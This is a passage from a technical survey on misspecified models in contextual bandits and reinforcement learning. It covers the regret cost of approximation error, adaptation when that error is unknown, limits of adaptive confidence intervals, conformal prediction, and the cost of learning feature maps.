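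In *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021) give the matching lower bound as Ω(d√T + ε√d·T), where Ω means "at least, up to a constant", and credit it to Lattimore and colleagues. They call ε√d·T the "price of misspecification" because d√T is the best possible regret for an exact model.

The upper and lower bounds match only up to logarithmic factors, which matter when d is small. The lower bound is a loss of ε√((d − 1)/(8 log k)) per round, for up to (k − 1)/2 rounds. With k = 20,000 actions, this is 0.9ε for d = 64 features and 7.2ε for d = 4,096, while √d is 8 and 64. For small d, the proofs therefore don't determine whether the unavoidable loss is close to ε or several times larger.

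Linear features can also be too inaccurate to be useful. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) studies how to find every action within a given tolerance of the best. Given a known bound L on the approximation error, the method adds L√d to its confidence radius. The paper also proves that once L exceeds a threshold, the lower bound on the number of samples is the same as without features. The threshold depends on the problem but is at most the difference between the highest and lowest expected rewards.

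Permanently dropping actions doesn't work when the available actions change from round to round, so Lattimore and colleagues return to the optimistic algorithm and add the term ε Σₛ |φᵀV⁻¹φₛ| to each action's total. The regret is then of order d√n log n + εn√(d log n).

Their example of what happens without the extra term has two features, no noise and best weights (½, −½). In the first half of the rounds, the available actions alternate between features (ε, 0) and (0, ε), and the best head's errors on them are −ε and +ε. The observed rewards are therefore −ε/2 and ε/2, as if the weights were (−½, ½). In the second half, the algorithm chooses between an action with features (2, 1), whose true reward is ½, and one with features (0, 0) and reward 0. Because it learned both weights with the wrong sign, it predicts −½ for the better action and never takes it. It loses ½ in each of these rounds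 however small ε is, as long as the first half lasted long enough for the intervals to shrink.

Thompson sampling can also lose a constant amount per round when every model it considers is wrong. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify all the cases with two actions and two candidate models, a much simpler setting than a linear head. When the models recommend different actions, the outcome depends on how well each model fits the data from each action. If each model fits the data from its own recommended action better than the other model does, the posterior settles on one of them at random, possibly the one with the wrong recommendation. If each fits those data worse, the posterior never settles, and the algorithm keeps switching between the two actions. In one of their examples, a firm choosing between a high and a low price either locks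 into one of them or alternates forever, although demand never changes. The posterior converges to the same model from any starting point only if that model fits better under both actions, and that model may still recommend the wrong action.

### Average error and worst-case error

In supervised learning, the factor √d does not appear. Lattimore and colleagues note that if test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, the average squared error of least squares is of order d/n + ε². This is because least squares is a projection, and a projection cannot increase the mean square of a function. Whatever part of Δ ends up in the fitted head, the remaining bias has a mean square of at most ε² over the input distribution.

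In the running example, the noise contributes about 0.00006 to the average squared error and the bias at most 0.0001, so a typical error is around 0.013. For any individual input, the error is only guaranteed to be at most 0.31, which is the half-width of 0.30 plus the best head's own error of 0.01. Both figures can hold because a mean squared error of ε² allows an error of 8ε on one input in 64. The typical error measured on random held-out data would not show such an error.

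An algorithm that takes the action with the highest prediction does not sample actions at random, because an error that raises an action's prediction makes that action more likely to be chosen. In the example with one good action among k, predicting 0 everywhere gives an average squared error of δ²/k but fails to identify the good action. A planner that uses a transition model has the same problem on a larger scale. It may compare thousands of action sequences, and it is likely to choose one whose predicted value is too high. A small average error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a planner's chosen action is good.

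Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, point out that a richer model can perform worse even with unlimited data, because adding features reduces ε but increases the factor that multiplies it. Going from 64 to 512 features multiplies √d by 2.8, so in the worst case the extra features help only if they reduce ε by more than that factor.

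### Decision processes

In a decision process, an agent has to estimate the value of the states that follow as well as the rewards, so errors in either matter. The usual measure is the *inherent Bellman error*. Planning one step backwards from a value function that is linear in the features may give a function that is no longer linear. The inherent Bellman error is the largest distance, over all such starting functions, from the result to the nearest linear function.

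Hu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL*, use this measure for M tasks that share a low-dimensional representation, which the algorithm has to learn. For bandits, they add Tε² per task to the squared radius of the confidence set, which corresponds to the ε√n derived above. For decision processes with H steps per episode and T episodes, the additional regret is of order HMT√d times the inherent Bellman error. They also prove a lower bound with the same term, and derive one for a single task as a by-product. The √d factor from bandits therefore also applies to decision processes, multiplied by the number of steps. With 64 features, 20 steps and an error of 0.01, the term is 1.6 per task and episode. Values in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so the upper bound is uninformative in this case.

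Approximation error remains a problem even with a simulator that can start from any state. Lattimore and colleagues show that an agent with such a simulator can find a policy within order ε√d/(1 − γ)² of the best, where γ is the discount factor and ε bounds the error in the values of all policies. For γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 100.

*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) finds the same linear growth in a more favourable setting, where the agent's actions do not affect the random influences and an algorithm can therefore learn without deliberate exploration. With approximate features, the algorithm's regret bound still gains a term proportional to the number of episodes and the inherent Bellman error.

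*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtains a different dependence on ε by changing the objective. The new objective penalizes the agent for departing from a given reference policy, as is common in the last stage of training language models. The best policy then shifts probability smoothly between actions as the estimated rewards change, so a small error in those estimates cannot make it jump to a single action. The loss per round is at most proportional to the squared error of the estimates. With a known ε, the additional regret is of order ηTε² for bandits and, up to logarithmic factors, ηH³Tε² for decision processes. A larger η means a weaker penalty.

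These bounds are relative to the best policy under the penalty, which may earn less reward than the best policy overall. They also have no dimension factor next to ε², but this is doubtful because the proof's sum of squared widths appears to omit a factor that must grow with Tε². Restoring that factor would bring the dimension back into the bounds.

### Features that amplify errors less

The factor √d is the worst case over feature maps, and for some the factor is much smaller. For least squares on independent observations, Maran and Szepesvári trace the amplification to the *Lebesgue constant*, the largest factor by which fitting can increase a function's maximum absolute value. With plentiful data, it is the largest value of Σₛ |φᵀV⁻¹φₛ| over all inputs. For 65 sines and cosines on an interval with evenly spread inputs, the constant is about 2.7, compared with a general bound of √65, or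 about 8.

The analysis extends to kernels, with the effective dimension replacing d. For one-dimensional periodic kernels whose higher frequencies have smaller weights, the error amplification is only logarithmic. An algorithm that chooses its own inputs can split the input space into regions and fit a separate regression in each, which keeps an error in one region from spreading to the others. Under suitable conditions on the kernel, this reduces the misspecification term in the regret from √γₙ·nε to nε, up to logarithmic factors, where γₙ is the maximal information gain. These results depend on structure that even common kernels may lack on a bounded domain and that neural network training does not ensure.

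Another hope is sparsity, meaning that only s of the d features matter but nobody knows which. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) shows that sparsity can remove the dependence on √d, but this takes many queries because the methods test the many possible sets of s features against each other. The guarantees compare as follows for d = 64, s = 3 and ε = 0.01.

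| Method | Prediction error | Queries, at most |
|---|---|---|
| No use of sparsity | 0.12 | 381 |
| Sparse, error of order ε√s | 0.10 | about 800,000 |
| Sparse, error of order ε | 0.04 | about 3 trillion |

The accuracy advantage grows with d, but so does the number of queries. Dong and Yang also prove that achieving a gap of order ε, or any gap that grows more slowly than sε, requires a number of queries exponential in s.

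Randomly compressing the features into fewer dimensions approximately preserves the predictions for a finite list of k actions. The error is then of order (log k)^¼·√ε after about √(log k)/ε queries, and neither depends on d. For 10,000 actions and ε = 0.01, the error is about 0.17 times an unspecified constant. Compression therefore offers no clear benefit with 64 features, where ε√d is 0.08, but it could with several thousand.

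## What can be guaranteed when the approximation error is unknown?

Training a network produces features but no value for ε. An algorithm can still achieve regret almost as low as if ε were known. It is mostly impossible, however, to construct a confidence set that is valid whatever ε is, because an algorithm can have low regret even when no one can tell how low it is.

### Running several guesses at once

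Lattimore and colleagues left open how to achieve the regret for known ε without knowing ε when the available actions change from round to round. Foster and colleagues solved this problem, replacing ε with an average, ε_T. This is the root mean square, over all T rounds, of the head's largest error among the actions available in each round, for the head that makes it smallest. If that head is wrong by 0.1 in one round out of 100 and exact in the others, ε_T is only 0.01.

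The building block is an algorithm that needs a value for ε. In each round it draws an action at random, favouring those with high predicted rewards, and a parameter γ controls how strongly. Exploration adds about d/γ to the regret per round, and prediction errors of size ε add about γε². The two terms are equal at γ = √d/ε, where each is ε√d. If the guess for ε is wrong by a factor c, their sum grows by a factor of (c + 1/c)/2, which is about 5 for c = 10 and 1.5 for c = e.

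A rough guess is therefore enough, and a few guesses cover the whole range. Foster and colleagues run about log T copies of the algorithm with the guesses e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and so on. For T = 10,000 rounds, that is nine copies. If the true value is 0.01, the misspecification term in the regret bound for the copy with the guess 0.0067 is only 8% above the ideal.

In each round, a *master* algorithm draws one copy at random, and only that copy chooses an action and learns from the outcome. The copy with the best guess may do badly at first and then rarely get the chance to learn. The less often the master draws a copy, the larger that copy's regret bound becomes. Foster and colleagues use a master whose own regret bound contains a negative term of the same size, which cancels this increase. The cancellation requires knowing d and T but not ε, because rare draws increase the part of the copy's bound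 that comes from learning and leave the part that comes from misspecification unchanged.

With a linear head, the regret is then at most of order

d√T·log T + ε_T√d·T

which matches the bound for known ε up to logarithms. Rewards must lie between −1 and 1, and the expected reward of an action in a given context must not change over time. The contexts and available actions can form any sequence that does not react to the algorithm's choices. The bound holds in expectation, so it does not limit the loss in a single run.

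Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2022), in *Contexts can be Cheap*, proved a bound that holds with high probability when contexts are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. For every candidate head θ, they compute the average feature vector of the actions that would be chosen under θ. Following θ is then equivalent to taking one fixed action with that feature vector, and its expected reward is linear in the same unknown weights. The problem then has a fixed list of actions, so the staged elimination method of Lattimore and colleagues can be used without knowing ε.

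These bounds contain the unknown misspecification ε, so nobody can compute their value. A user knows that the regret is close to the best possible worst-case rate, but not whether that means losing 0.001 or 0.5 per round. Foster and colleagues remark that it does not seem possible to estimate ε without knowing the true reward function. The master's final preference can't be used to estimate ε either, because it depends only on which copy earned more.

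### Falling back when rewards drop

Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, use a single algorithm and monitor its rewards. Their opening example shows the harm they want to prevent. The context x is uniform between 0 and 1. The first action has expected reward 1 if x is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise, while the second always has expected reward 1/2. After every epoch, the algorithm refits a linear model for each action using only that epoch's data.

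With a good linear fit, the algorithm rarely takes the first action unless x is above one half. In that range the reward is always about 1, so the next fit can predict high rewards everywhere, and the algorithm starts taking the first action in the wrong contexts too. Those mistakes make the data more balanced, which improves the fit, and the cycle repeats. In the simulations, average regret fell at first and then rose.

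Their remedy, Safe-FALCON, works as follows.

1. Each epoch is twice as long as the previous one. At its end, the algorithm refits the model and computes a lower confidence bound on the expected reward of the policy it has just used. This bound is the average observed reward minus a margin for chance, which is about 0.02 after 10,000 rounds, and it does not depend on the model being right.
2. The best of these lower bounds is also a lower bound on what the optimal policy earns. If the model were exact, total reward could fall below that level only by the known regret of the original algorithm plus some noise.
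3. The algorithm checks this at intervals that double within each epoch. If total reward is lower than an exact model allows, it returns permanently to the earlier policy with the highest lower bound.

The test detects misspecification only when it does harm, so a wrong model that still ranks the actions correctly will pass, as it should. In the example with two actions, Safe-FALCON detected the problem some time after the twelfth epoch, or after several thousand rounds, and regret per round then stayed constant. After detection, the algorithm stops learning for good, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues name as something to improve.

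The approximation error adds regret of order √(KB)·T over T rounds with K actions. For each policy that the model class can produce, the best model in the class has some mean squared error on data from that policy, and B is the largest of these errors. The guarantee requires that contexts are drawn independently from one distribution and that the regression's convergence rate is known. A matching lower bound applies to algorithms that choose actions only through models in the class.

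| Method | Extra regret from misspecification | Type of bound | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | ε_T√d·T | in expectation | any sequence that does not react |
| Hanna and colleagues | ε√d·T log T | high probability | random |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | √(KB)·T | high probability | random |

### What held-out data show about ε

Trusting a model whenever it passes a test of fit is risky, because the test can miss a damaging bias. *Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2023) examines this strategy for a choice between two estimates of one number, a precise one that may be biased and a noisier one that is not. In the paper's example, using the precise estimate unless a test rejected it gave a mean squared error up to 118% above that of an oracle who knows how large the bias may be. The worst case was a moderate bias, which passed the test about half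 the time. An estimator that moves gradually from one estimate to the other had a mean squared error at most 44% above the oracle's.

The more serious problem for a guarantee is that a passed test limits how often large errors occur, but not how large they can be. Suppose 10,000 test inputs, drawn from the same distribution as future inputs and measured without noise, all show errors below 0.01. If a fraction p of inputs had larger errors, the test set would contain none of them with probability (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% for p = 0.0003. The test therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that larger errors affect at most 0.03% of inputs. A system that makes a million predictions a day could still encounter such inputs 300 times a day, and an algorithm that searches for high predictions could encounter them much more often. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million test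 inputs.

Noise makes even the average approximation error hard to measure. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1, a typical approximation error of 0.01 raises the mean squared residual from 0.0100 to 0.0101. That increase is smaller than the random fluctuation in the mean over 10,000 points, which is about 0.00014. If the noise level is also unknown, approximation error can be mistaken for noise unless the same inputs are measured repeatedly.

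Smoothness would help to bound the error between test points. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the error at any input is at most the error at the nearest test point plus L times the distance to that point. But the user then needs to know L instead of ε. The gaps between test points are also large in high dimensions, since a grid of 10,000 points in a ten-dimensional cube has only about 2.5 points per axis.

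### Why valid intervals cannot adapt

Low (1997) proved in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* that, in many standard problems, the data cannot show how smooth the function is, or how small ε is, well enough to narrow the intervals when the model is good.

He compares the true function, f₀, with another function, f₁, that the user has not ruled out. Suppose the two produce almost the same data but differ by b at the input of interest. A valid 95% interval must contain the value of f₁ there at least 95% of the time when f₁ is true. Since the data look almost the same under f₀, the interval must contain that value nearly as often when f₀ is true. The same applies to every function between the two, so the interval must span most of the gap b on average.

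Suppose a learned head is exact, but the user cannot rule out an error of up to b, in either direction, on a region with probability 1 in 100,000. The chance that any of 10,000 random observations falls in this region is just under 10%. A valid 95% interval for an input in the region must therefore contain each value within b of the truth at least 85% of the time. Its average length is then at least 1.7b, compared with 2b for an interval that allows for the worst error, so the interval is hardly shorter even though the head is exact. Only observations from the region would help. An algorithm that can choose its inputs could collect them, but it would have to do so in every such region.

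Low's main application is estimating a probability density at a point. If the user allows that the density may have only one bounded derivative, the length of a valid confidence interval shrinks no faster than n^(−1/3), even if the true density is infinitely smooth. Estimators can often achieve nearly the best accuracy for several degrees of smoothness at once, but Low concludes that no data-based claim about their accuracy can adapt to the smoothness in the same way.

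Armstrong and Kolesár (2015) quantified these limits in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models* for functions whose slope is at most a known constant. Consider a confidence interval that is valid for all these functions but designed to be short when the true function is flat. Even when the function is flat, this interval is less than 5% shorter, for large samples, than a fixed-length interval designed for the worst case. Methods that choose the smoothness from the data must therefore either shorten the interval by almost nothing or miss the truth too often for some functions. In simulations, several popular methods missed the truth too often.

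*Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness* (2017) gives a result that applies almost directly to linear heads. It covers any set of possible functions that is convex and symmetric, meaning that the set also contains the average of any two members and the negative of any member. The functions within ε of some head on given features form such a set. At 95% confidence, a valid interval made as short as possible for one simple function is still at least 71.7% as long as the best fixed-length interval. Suppose an interval must be valid for errors up to 0.1, with inputs fixed in advance and normal noise of known variance. If the head turns out to be exact, the interval can be at most 28% shorter than one whose length always allows for an error of 0.1, and the possible saving is typically much smaller.

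In other problems, not knowing how wrong the model is can lengthen a confidence interval far more. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) studies intervals for the mean of n normal observations when an unknown share of them, at most 5%, may have been replaced by arbitrary values. If the share is known to be zero, the interval's length is of order 1/√n. If the share is unknown, the length is of order 1/√(log n), even when no observation has been replaced. For 10,000 observations these rates are 0.01 and 0.33, ignoring constants. The sample median still estimates the mean at the best possible rate when the share is unknown.

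One option is to assume something that breaks the symmetry or convexity. Low notes that adaptive intervals exist for some classes of monotone functions, and *Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (2013) develops this approach. An engineer may know that more throttle never reduces a car's acceleration, but ordinary network training does not ensure that the error of a head has such a shape. The other option is to stop requiring the interval to be valid at every input.

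### Conformal prediction: coverage without realizability

*Conformal prediction* needs neither ε nor realizability, because it guarantees only that, on average, its intervals miss at most a chosen share α of new outcomes. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) describes its standard form. The *split* version trains the network and the head on one part of the data, then keeps both fixed and uses the other n observations for calibration. It computes the absolute residual |y − θ̂·φ(x)| for each calibration point and sorts the residuals from smallest to largest. The interval for a new input is θ̂·φ(x) ± q, where q is the residual at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

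Suppose α is 20% and the nine calibration residuals are

0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.18, 0.24, 0.90

Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, q is the eighth-smallest residual, 0.24. If the head predicts 1.50 for a new input, the interval runs from 1.26 to 1.74. Before anyone sees the data, the new residual is equally likely to have any rank among the ten residuals. It is at most q if its rank is from 1 to 8, which has probability 80%. For 95% coverage, q would have to be the tenth of nine residuals, so the interval would be infinite. A finite interval at that level requires at least 19 calibration points.

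The proof uses only the ranks, so it holds for any network, any head and any noise distribution, and for small samples. It requires the data to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration points and the new point is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The proof also holds when the features and the head are trained on the same outcomes, because the calibration points were not used in training.

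Conformal prediction also does not reveal ε. In the example, q would still be 0.24 if the largest residual were 90 instead of 0.90. The interval is also for the next outcome, not its expected value. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, a 95% interval needs a half-width of about 0.20 even if the head is perfect, and more data will not reduce that width.

An interval can have the promised coverage on average and still always miss the true value for some inputs. In the earlier example, the function is x², the only features are 1 and x, and inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With plenty of data, least squares predicts about one third everywhere. For 90% coverage, q is about 0.48, and the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.81. It contains the true value for every x between −0.9 and 0.9, and for no x outside that range. A planner that favors large values of x² would choose inputs near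 −1 or 1, where the interval always misses.

The score can instead be each residual divided by √(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ), with V computed from the training data. The intervals are then wider in directions that those data cover poorly, and the coverage guarantee stays the same. This would help only a little in the example with x², because V does not measure misfit.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration points and a target of 90%, the coverage from a particular set typically varies by about one percentage point. The guarantee also applies to only one prediction at a time, so a transition model with 95% intervals misses about 5 times in 100 steps. To cover all 100 steps at once with probability 95%, the simplest correction requires 99.95% coverage at each step, which takes at least 1,999 calibration points. Even then, every step must be exchangeable with the calibration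 data, which fails if the model uses its own predictions as inputs.

### When the agent collects the data

Exchangeability also fails when an algorithm uses earlier outcomes to choose its next input. *Conformal bandits* (2025) uses split conformal intervals in a bandit algorithm, but the coverage guarantee it starts from assumes exchangeability, which a bandit's choices generally violate.

Prinster and colleagues extend the guarantee by weighting the calibration residuals. Each residual's weight is the probability that its observation came last, given all the observations but not their order. If the data are exchangeable, all the weights are equal. In general, computing the weights requires adding up the probabilities of all (n + 1)! orderings under an unknown distribution. If the outcome depends on the input in the same way throughout and only the agent's selection rule changes, the unknown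 parts cancel. The weights then depend only on the probabilities with which the agent selected its inputs, which it can record. The exact sum still has too many terms to compute after more than a few steps, so the practical version includes only the last few selections and gives up the exact guarantee.

In tests on protein design, a small neural network started with 32 training and 32 calibration measurements, then selected ten more proteins, favouring those with high predictions. Ordinary conformal intervals fell below their target coverage. The weighted intervals met it when the weights accounted for three or four past selections, but some of these intervals were infinitely wide. The weighted method also maintained its coverage over 70 steps of a task in which the agent selected the inputs it was least certain about.

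These intervals are valid for inputs that a given selection rule produces. If the agent uses the intervals to choose the rule, it tends to pick one whose risk the data understate, and the guarantee no longer holds. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) addresses this case. The method starts with a safe policy whose average loss is at most α and a new policy that may earn a higher reward but whose risk is unknown. It follows the new policy but caps each action's probability at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It raises β in steps from a small value, estimates the loss at each step from reweighted past data plus a safety margin, and stops before the estimate exceeds α.

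For losses between 0 and B, the expected loss of the resulting policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·s

where s measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one observation is replaced by another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and s = 0.05, the limit is 0.145. The reward and loss functions can be anything within these bounds, so realizability plays no role. In an experiment on designing artificial sequences, over 80% of the proposals soon violated the constraints without this control, while the method kept violations near the chosen limit.

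The guarantee still depends on substantial assumptions. Someone has to supply the safe policy, the distribution of contexts must stay the same, and both policies must give positive probability to the same actions. The last condition excludes an optimistic algorithm that always takes the action with the highest total. The exact weights again take too much computation, so the experiments used estimates. The guarantee holds on average over contexts and data sets, so it does not show that a particular action is safe in a particular context.

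Other methods make no assumptions about how the data are generated. They adjust the size of the prediction sets as outcomes arrive, so that the share of misses approaches α over time. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) treats each candidate size as an action in a bandit problem and proves that low regret implies the right long-run coverage, even if the algorithm receives only some of the outcomes. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) compares several such methods, whose guarantees limit the miss rate after any finite number of rounds. But a rule that gives an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one otherwise also achieves 90% coverage. Long-run coverage alone therefore allows the misses to fall in the rounds where an error does the most damage.

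## What does it cost to learn the features before freezing them?

Fitting the features and the head to the same outcomes violates the predictability condition that confidence sets for the head rely on, and the resulting error can be large.

Suppose 100 outcomes are pure noise with variance 1, and each of 1,000 candidate features is +1 or −1 at random on every observation. Every true coefficient is then zero. For a feature chosen in advance, the estimated coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the usual 95% interval has a half-width of about 0.2. But the largest of the 1,000 estimates is typically about 0.35 in size. If that estimate is positive, an analyst who picks its feature and computes the usual interval gets roughly 0.15 to 0.55, which excludes the true value of zero. An error like this happens in practically every repetition, because about 50 of the 1,000 intervals exclude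 zero and the analyst always picks the one farthest from it.

More data do not help, because the interval narrows as the best-looking coefficient shrinks. With 10,000 outcomes, that coefficient falls to about 0.035, but the interval's half-width falls to 0.02. The confidence ellipsoid gives a wider interval, ±0.42 for 100 outcomes if S = 1, but after a search over a million features, the best-looking coefficient would be about 0.5, so even this interval would exclude zero.

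Training a network searches over far more than a million feature maps and favours features that help to predict the outcomes, including those that happen to match the noise. To keep the guarantee valid, one can either use separate data sets to learn the features and fit the linear model, or widen the confidence set until it holds for every map the search could have returned.

### Splitting the sample

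In the toy example, the analyst could choose the feature using 50 of the outcomes and estimate its coefficient from the other 50. The chosen feature's estimated coefficient is about 0.5 in the first half, but in the second half the estimate is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.14. An interval of ±0.28 around the second estimate then contains the true value 95% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to any network, whatever its architecture or training method, even if training went badly. Given the first sample, φ is a fixed function that can't depend on noise that arrives later, so the predictability condition holds. Halving the data for the head increases the half-width moderately. In the running example with 64 features, it grows from 0.22 with 10,000 observations to 0.30 with 5,000.

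However, the guarantee is conditional on φ. It concerns the best head on the features that training produced, and that head's error, ε, is unknown.

*Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (Lin, Yang and Mo, 2026) develops this approach for a bandit with a budget. A web platform decides which of K promotions, if any, to offer each customer. The outcome is a baseline that depends on the customer, plus the effect of the promotion, plus noise. The head has to predict only the effects. The algorithm randomizes between promotions and subtracts the average feature vector under that randomization from each feature vector, which cancels the baseline however complicated it is.

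For the neural version, they train a network with one hidden layer of m units on logged data and freeze it before the first round. Each promotion has its own head, so the regression has D = Km features. The main assumptions are:

- The log is independent of the data that arrive later.
- Some head of bounded length predicts the effect of every promotion on every customer to within ε.
- Customers are independent draws from one distribution.
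- The noise is bounded, and its distribution does not depend on the promotion.
- While several promotions remain plausible, the algorithm randomizes enough to learn the differences between them.

The condition on the noise excludes yes-or-no outcomes such as purchases, because their variance changes with their probability.

After t rounds, the confidence radius contains the term ε√t, as in the earlier bound for a known approximation error. For a fixed budget per round and ε at most 1, the regret over T rounds is, up to logarithms, of order

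D√T + ε√D·T

The second term stays below the first only if ε is at most about √(D/T). For D = 64, ignoring constants, that limit is 0.1 after 6,000 rounds and 0.008 after a million. Lin and colleagues treat ε as a certified input and do not derive it from the network's width, the log's size or the optimizer.

The log of old data supplies both the features and a starting value for the head, so also counting it as evidence about the head would use it twice. The matrix V therefore starts from the ridge penalty alone. The radius allows for the largest error in the starting value that the bounds on the weights permit, unless someone supplies a tighter limit.

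The constants in the theorem are too large for practical use. With four promotions, 16 hidden units, feature vectors of length at most 1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires a ridge penalty of about 11,600 for 6,000 rounds. The data from those rounds add at most 47 to that penalty per direction on average, so the intervals hardly shrink. Lin and colleagues used calibrated widths and a different randomization rule in their experiments, which the theorem does not cover. On simulated effects that a linear model of the raw inputs cannot represent, the frozen network had a regret of 906 after 6,000 rounds, compared with 945 for the linear model. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

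### Covering every candidate at once

The other repair uses all the data for both purposes. If there are N candidate maps, the analyst computes each confidence set at level δ/N instead of δ. All N sets then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the set for the chosen map holds too, however the analyst chose it. For the toy example, the standard tail bound for normal noise gives a half-width of

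0.1·√(2 log(2 · 1,000/0.05)) ≈ 0.46

which is wide enough for the best-looking coefficient of 0.35. In the confidence ellipsoid, log(1/δ) becomes log(N/δ). The table applies both formulas to different numbers of candidates. The last row counts every setting of a small network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each.

| Candidate maps | Half-width with one feature, 100 observations | Half-width with 64 features, 10,000 observations |
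|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 1 million | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| All settings of the small network | 47 | 3.8 |

Choosing among a million maps adds almost nothing to the radius when each has 64 features, because most of the radius already comes from uncertainty about the 64 weights. For the network, the bound gives no information, since the true value in that example must lie between −1 and 1 anyway. Bringing the half-width back to 0.22 would take about 3 million observations, or roughly 300 per weight. This count is pessimistic because many settings of the weights produce almost the same features, but finer measures of a network's complexity also tend to give very large numbers.

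### Choosing among a few maps

A short list of candidates therefore adds little to the regret bound. The candidates can be real networks if they were trained on other data. *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2021) studies M candidate maps that all satisfy realizability. Its algorithm, LEADER, runs one ridge regression per map on all the data, each with a confidence set at level δ/M, so every map gives a valid upper bound on the reward of each action. LEADER keeps the lowest of these bounds for each action and chooses the action whose remaining bound is highest. Its regret bound matches that of the optimistic algorithm on the best map, except for a logarithmic dependence on M.

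A map with more features can be better than one with fewer, because with some maps regret stops growing after a finite time. This requires the feature vectors of the optimal actions, taken over all contexts, to span the whole feature space. Suppose a news site has two kinds of reader, and the best article has features (1, 0) for one kind and (0, 1) for the other. Showing each reader the best article for them then keeps measuring both weights. If the best article has features (1, 0) for all readers, showing it never measures the second weight, so the site has to show worse articles occasionally to check it.

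The proof of constant regret assumes that contexts are random and that the best action beats every inferior one by at least some fixed gap. The optimistic algorithm takes inferior actions only about (log t)² times in t rounds, so nearly all its data come from optimal actions. If those actions cover every direction, the smallest eigenvalue of V grows in proportion to t, and every interval eventually becomes narrower than the gap, after which the algorithm makes no mistakes. Papini and colleagues also prove that, with finitely many contexts, the algorithm's regret grows at least logarithmically if this coverage is missing.

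The theorem does not usefully predict when regret stops growing. For six features of length at most 1, a gap of 1 and δ = 0.01, its bound on that time is more than 5 billion rounds. In a simulation, however, a six-dimensional map with the coverage property did better than a two-dimensional map without it.

Papini and colleagues also looked for the property in learned features. They trained a small network on ratings of 40 jokes by 19,181 users, treated its last layer as the ground truth, and fitted seven smaller networks to copy its predictions. Six of the seven had the property. This suggests the property may be common in learned features, although the experiment was designed so that realizability nearly held.

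*Scalable Representation Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits with Constant Regret Guarantees* (Tirinzoni, Papini and colleagues, 2022) allows some of the candidate maps to be wrong. Its algorithm, BanditSRL, works in phases that double in length. At the start of each phase, it discards maps whose squared error on past data is too large compared with the best map's. From the rest, it selects the map whose features the data cover best, measured by the smallest eigenvalue of V without the ridge penalty. It then runs any standard bandit algorithm on that map, but stops exploring in contexts where one action is clearly best.

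If exactly one realizable map has the coverage property, regret is again constant and depends on the number of candidates only through logarithms. But regret may grow in proportion to time until the algorithm has discarded the wrong maps, which can take many rounds. With 13 candidates of six features each, the margin for discarding a map takes about 600,000 rounds to fall to a mean squared error of 0.01. The theorem also requires every wrong map to have a noticeable average error whichever actions the algorithm takes.

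These guarantees hold for a finite list of maps. Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested a version that trains a network, replacing the search through the list with gradient descent on the squared error plus a term that rewards coverage. This version matched or outperformed other neural bandit methods on four standard data sets, but no theorem applies to it.

### When selection costs more than learning

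*On the Complexity of Representation Learning in Contextual Linear Bandits* (Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2022) shows that selecting a map can incur much more regret without such favourable assumptions. The paper considers algorithms that must perform well for every reward function that some candidate map can represent. In the long run, the regret of such an algorithm grows like C·log T, and the paper determines the smallest possible C for each problem. This smallest C is never lower than the value for the hardest realizable map in the set.

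C can also be far higher when the map has to be learned. In one example, there are 100 contexts and 11 actions, with the same gap Δ between the best action and every other one. There is a set of 100 maps, each with 11 features, that all represent the true rewards exactly. C is at most 20/Δ if the algorithm is given any one of these maps in advance, but 2,000/Δ if all 100 are candidates, the same as for a table that ignores the features.

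An algorithm cannot assume that all the maps are right, even when they are. For other reward functions in the class, only one map may be right, and the algorithm has to explore enough to rule those functions out. LEADER avoids this exploration because it is allowed to assume that every candidate map is realizable.

The full table can represent any reward function, which makes it a safe fallback. But the result implies that including it among the candidates makes the long-run cost that of learning the table, however good the other maps are. Similarly, when the maps are nested, each adding features to the previous one, the long-run cost is that of the largest map, although known algorithms can benefit from a smaller one in the early rounds.

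Selecting a feature map adds no regret in the long run if only one map is realizable and every other map makes detectable errors on the optimal actions. The algorithm then identifies the wrong maps while taking the best actions.

### Features shared by many tasks

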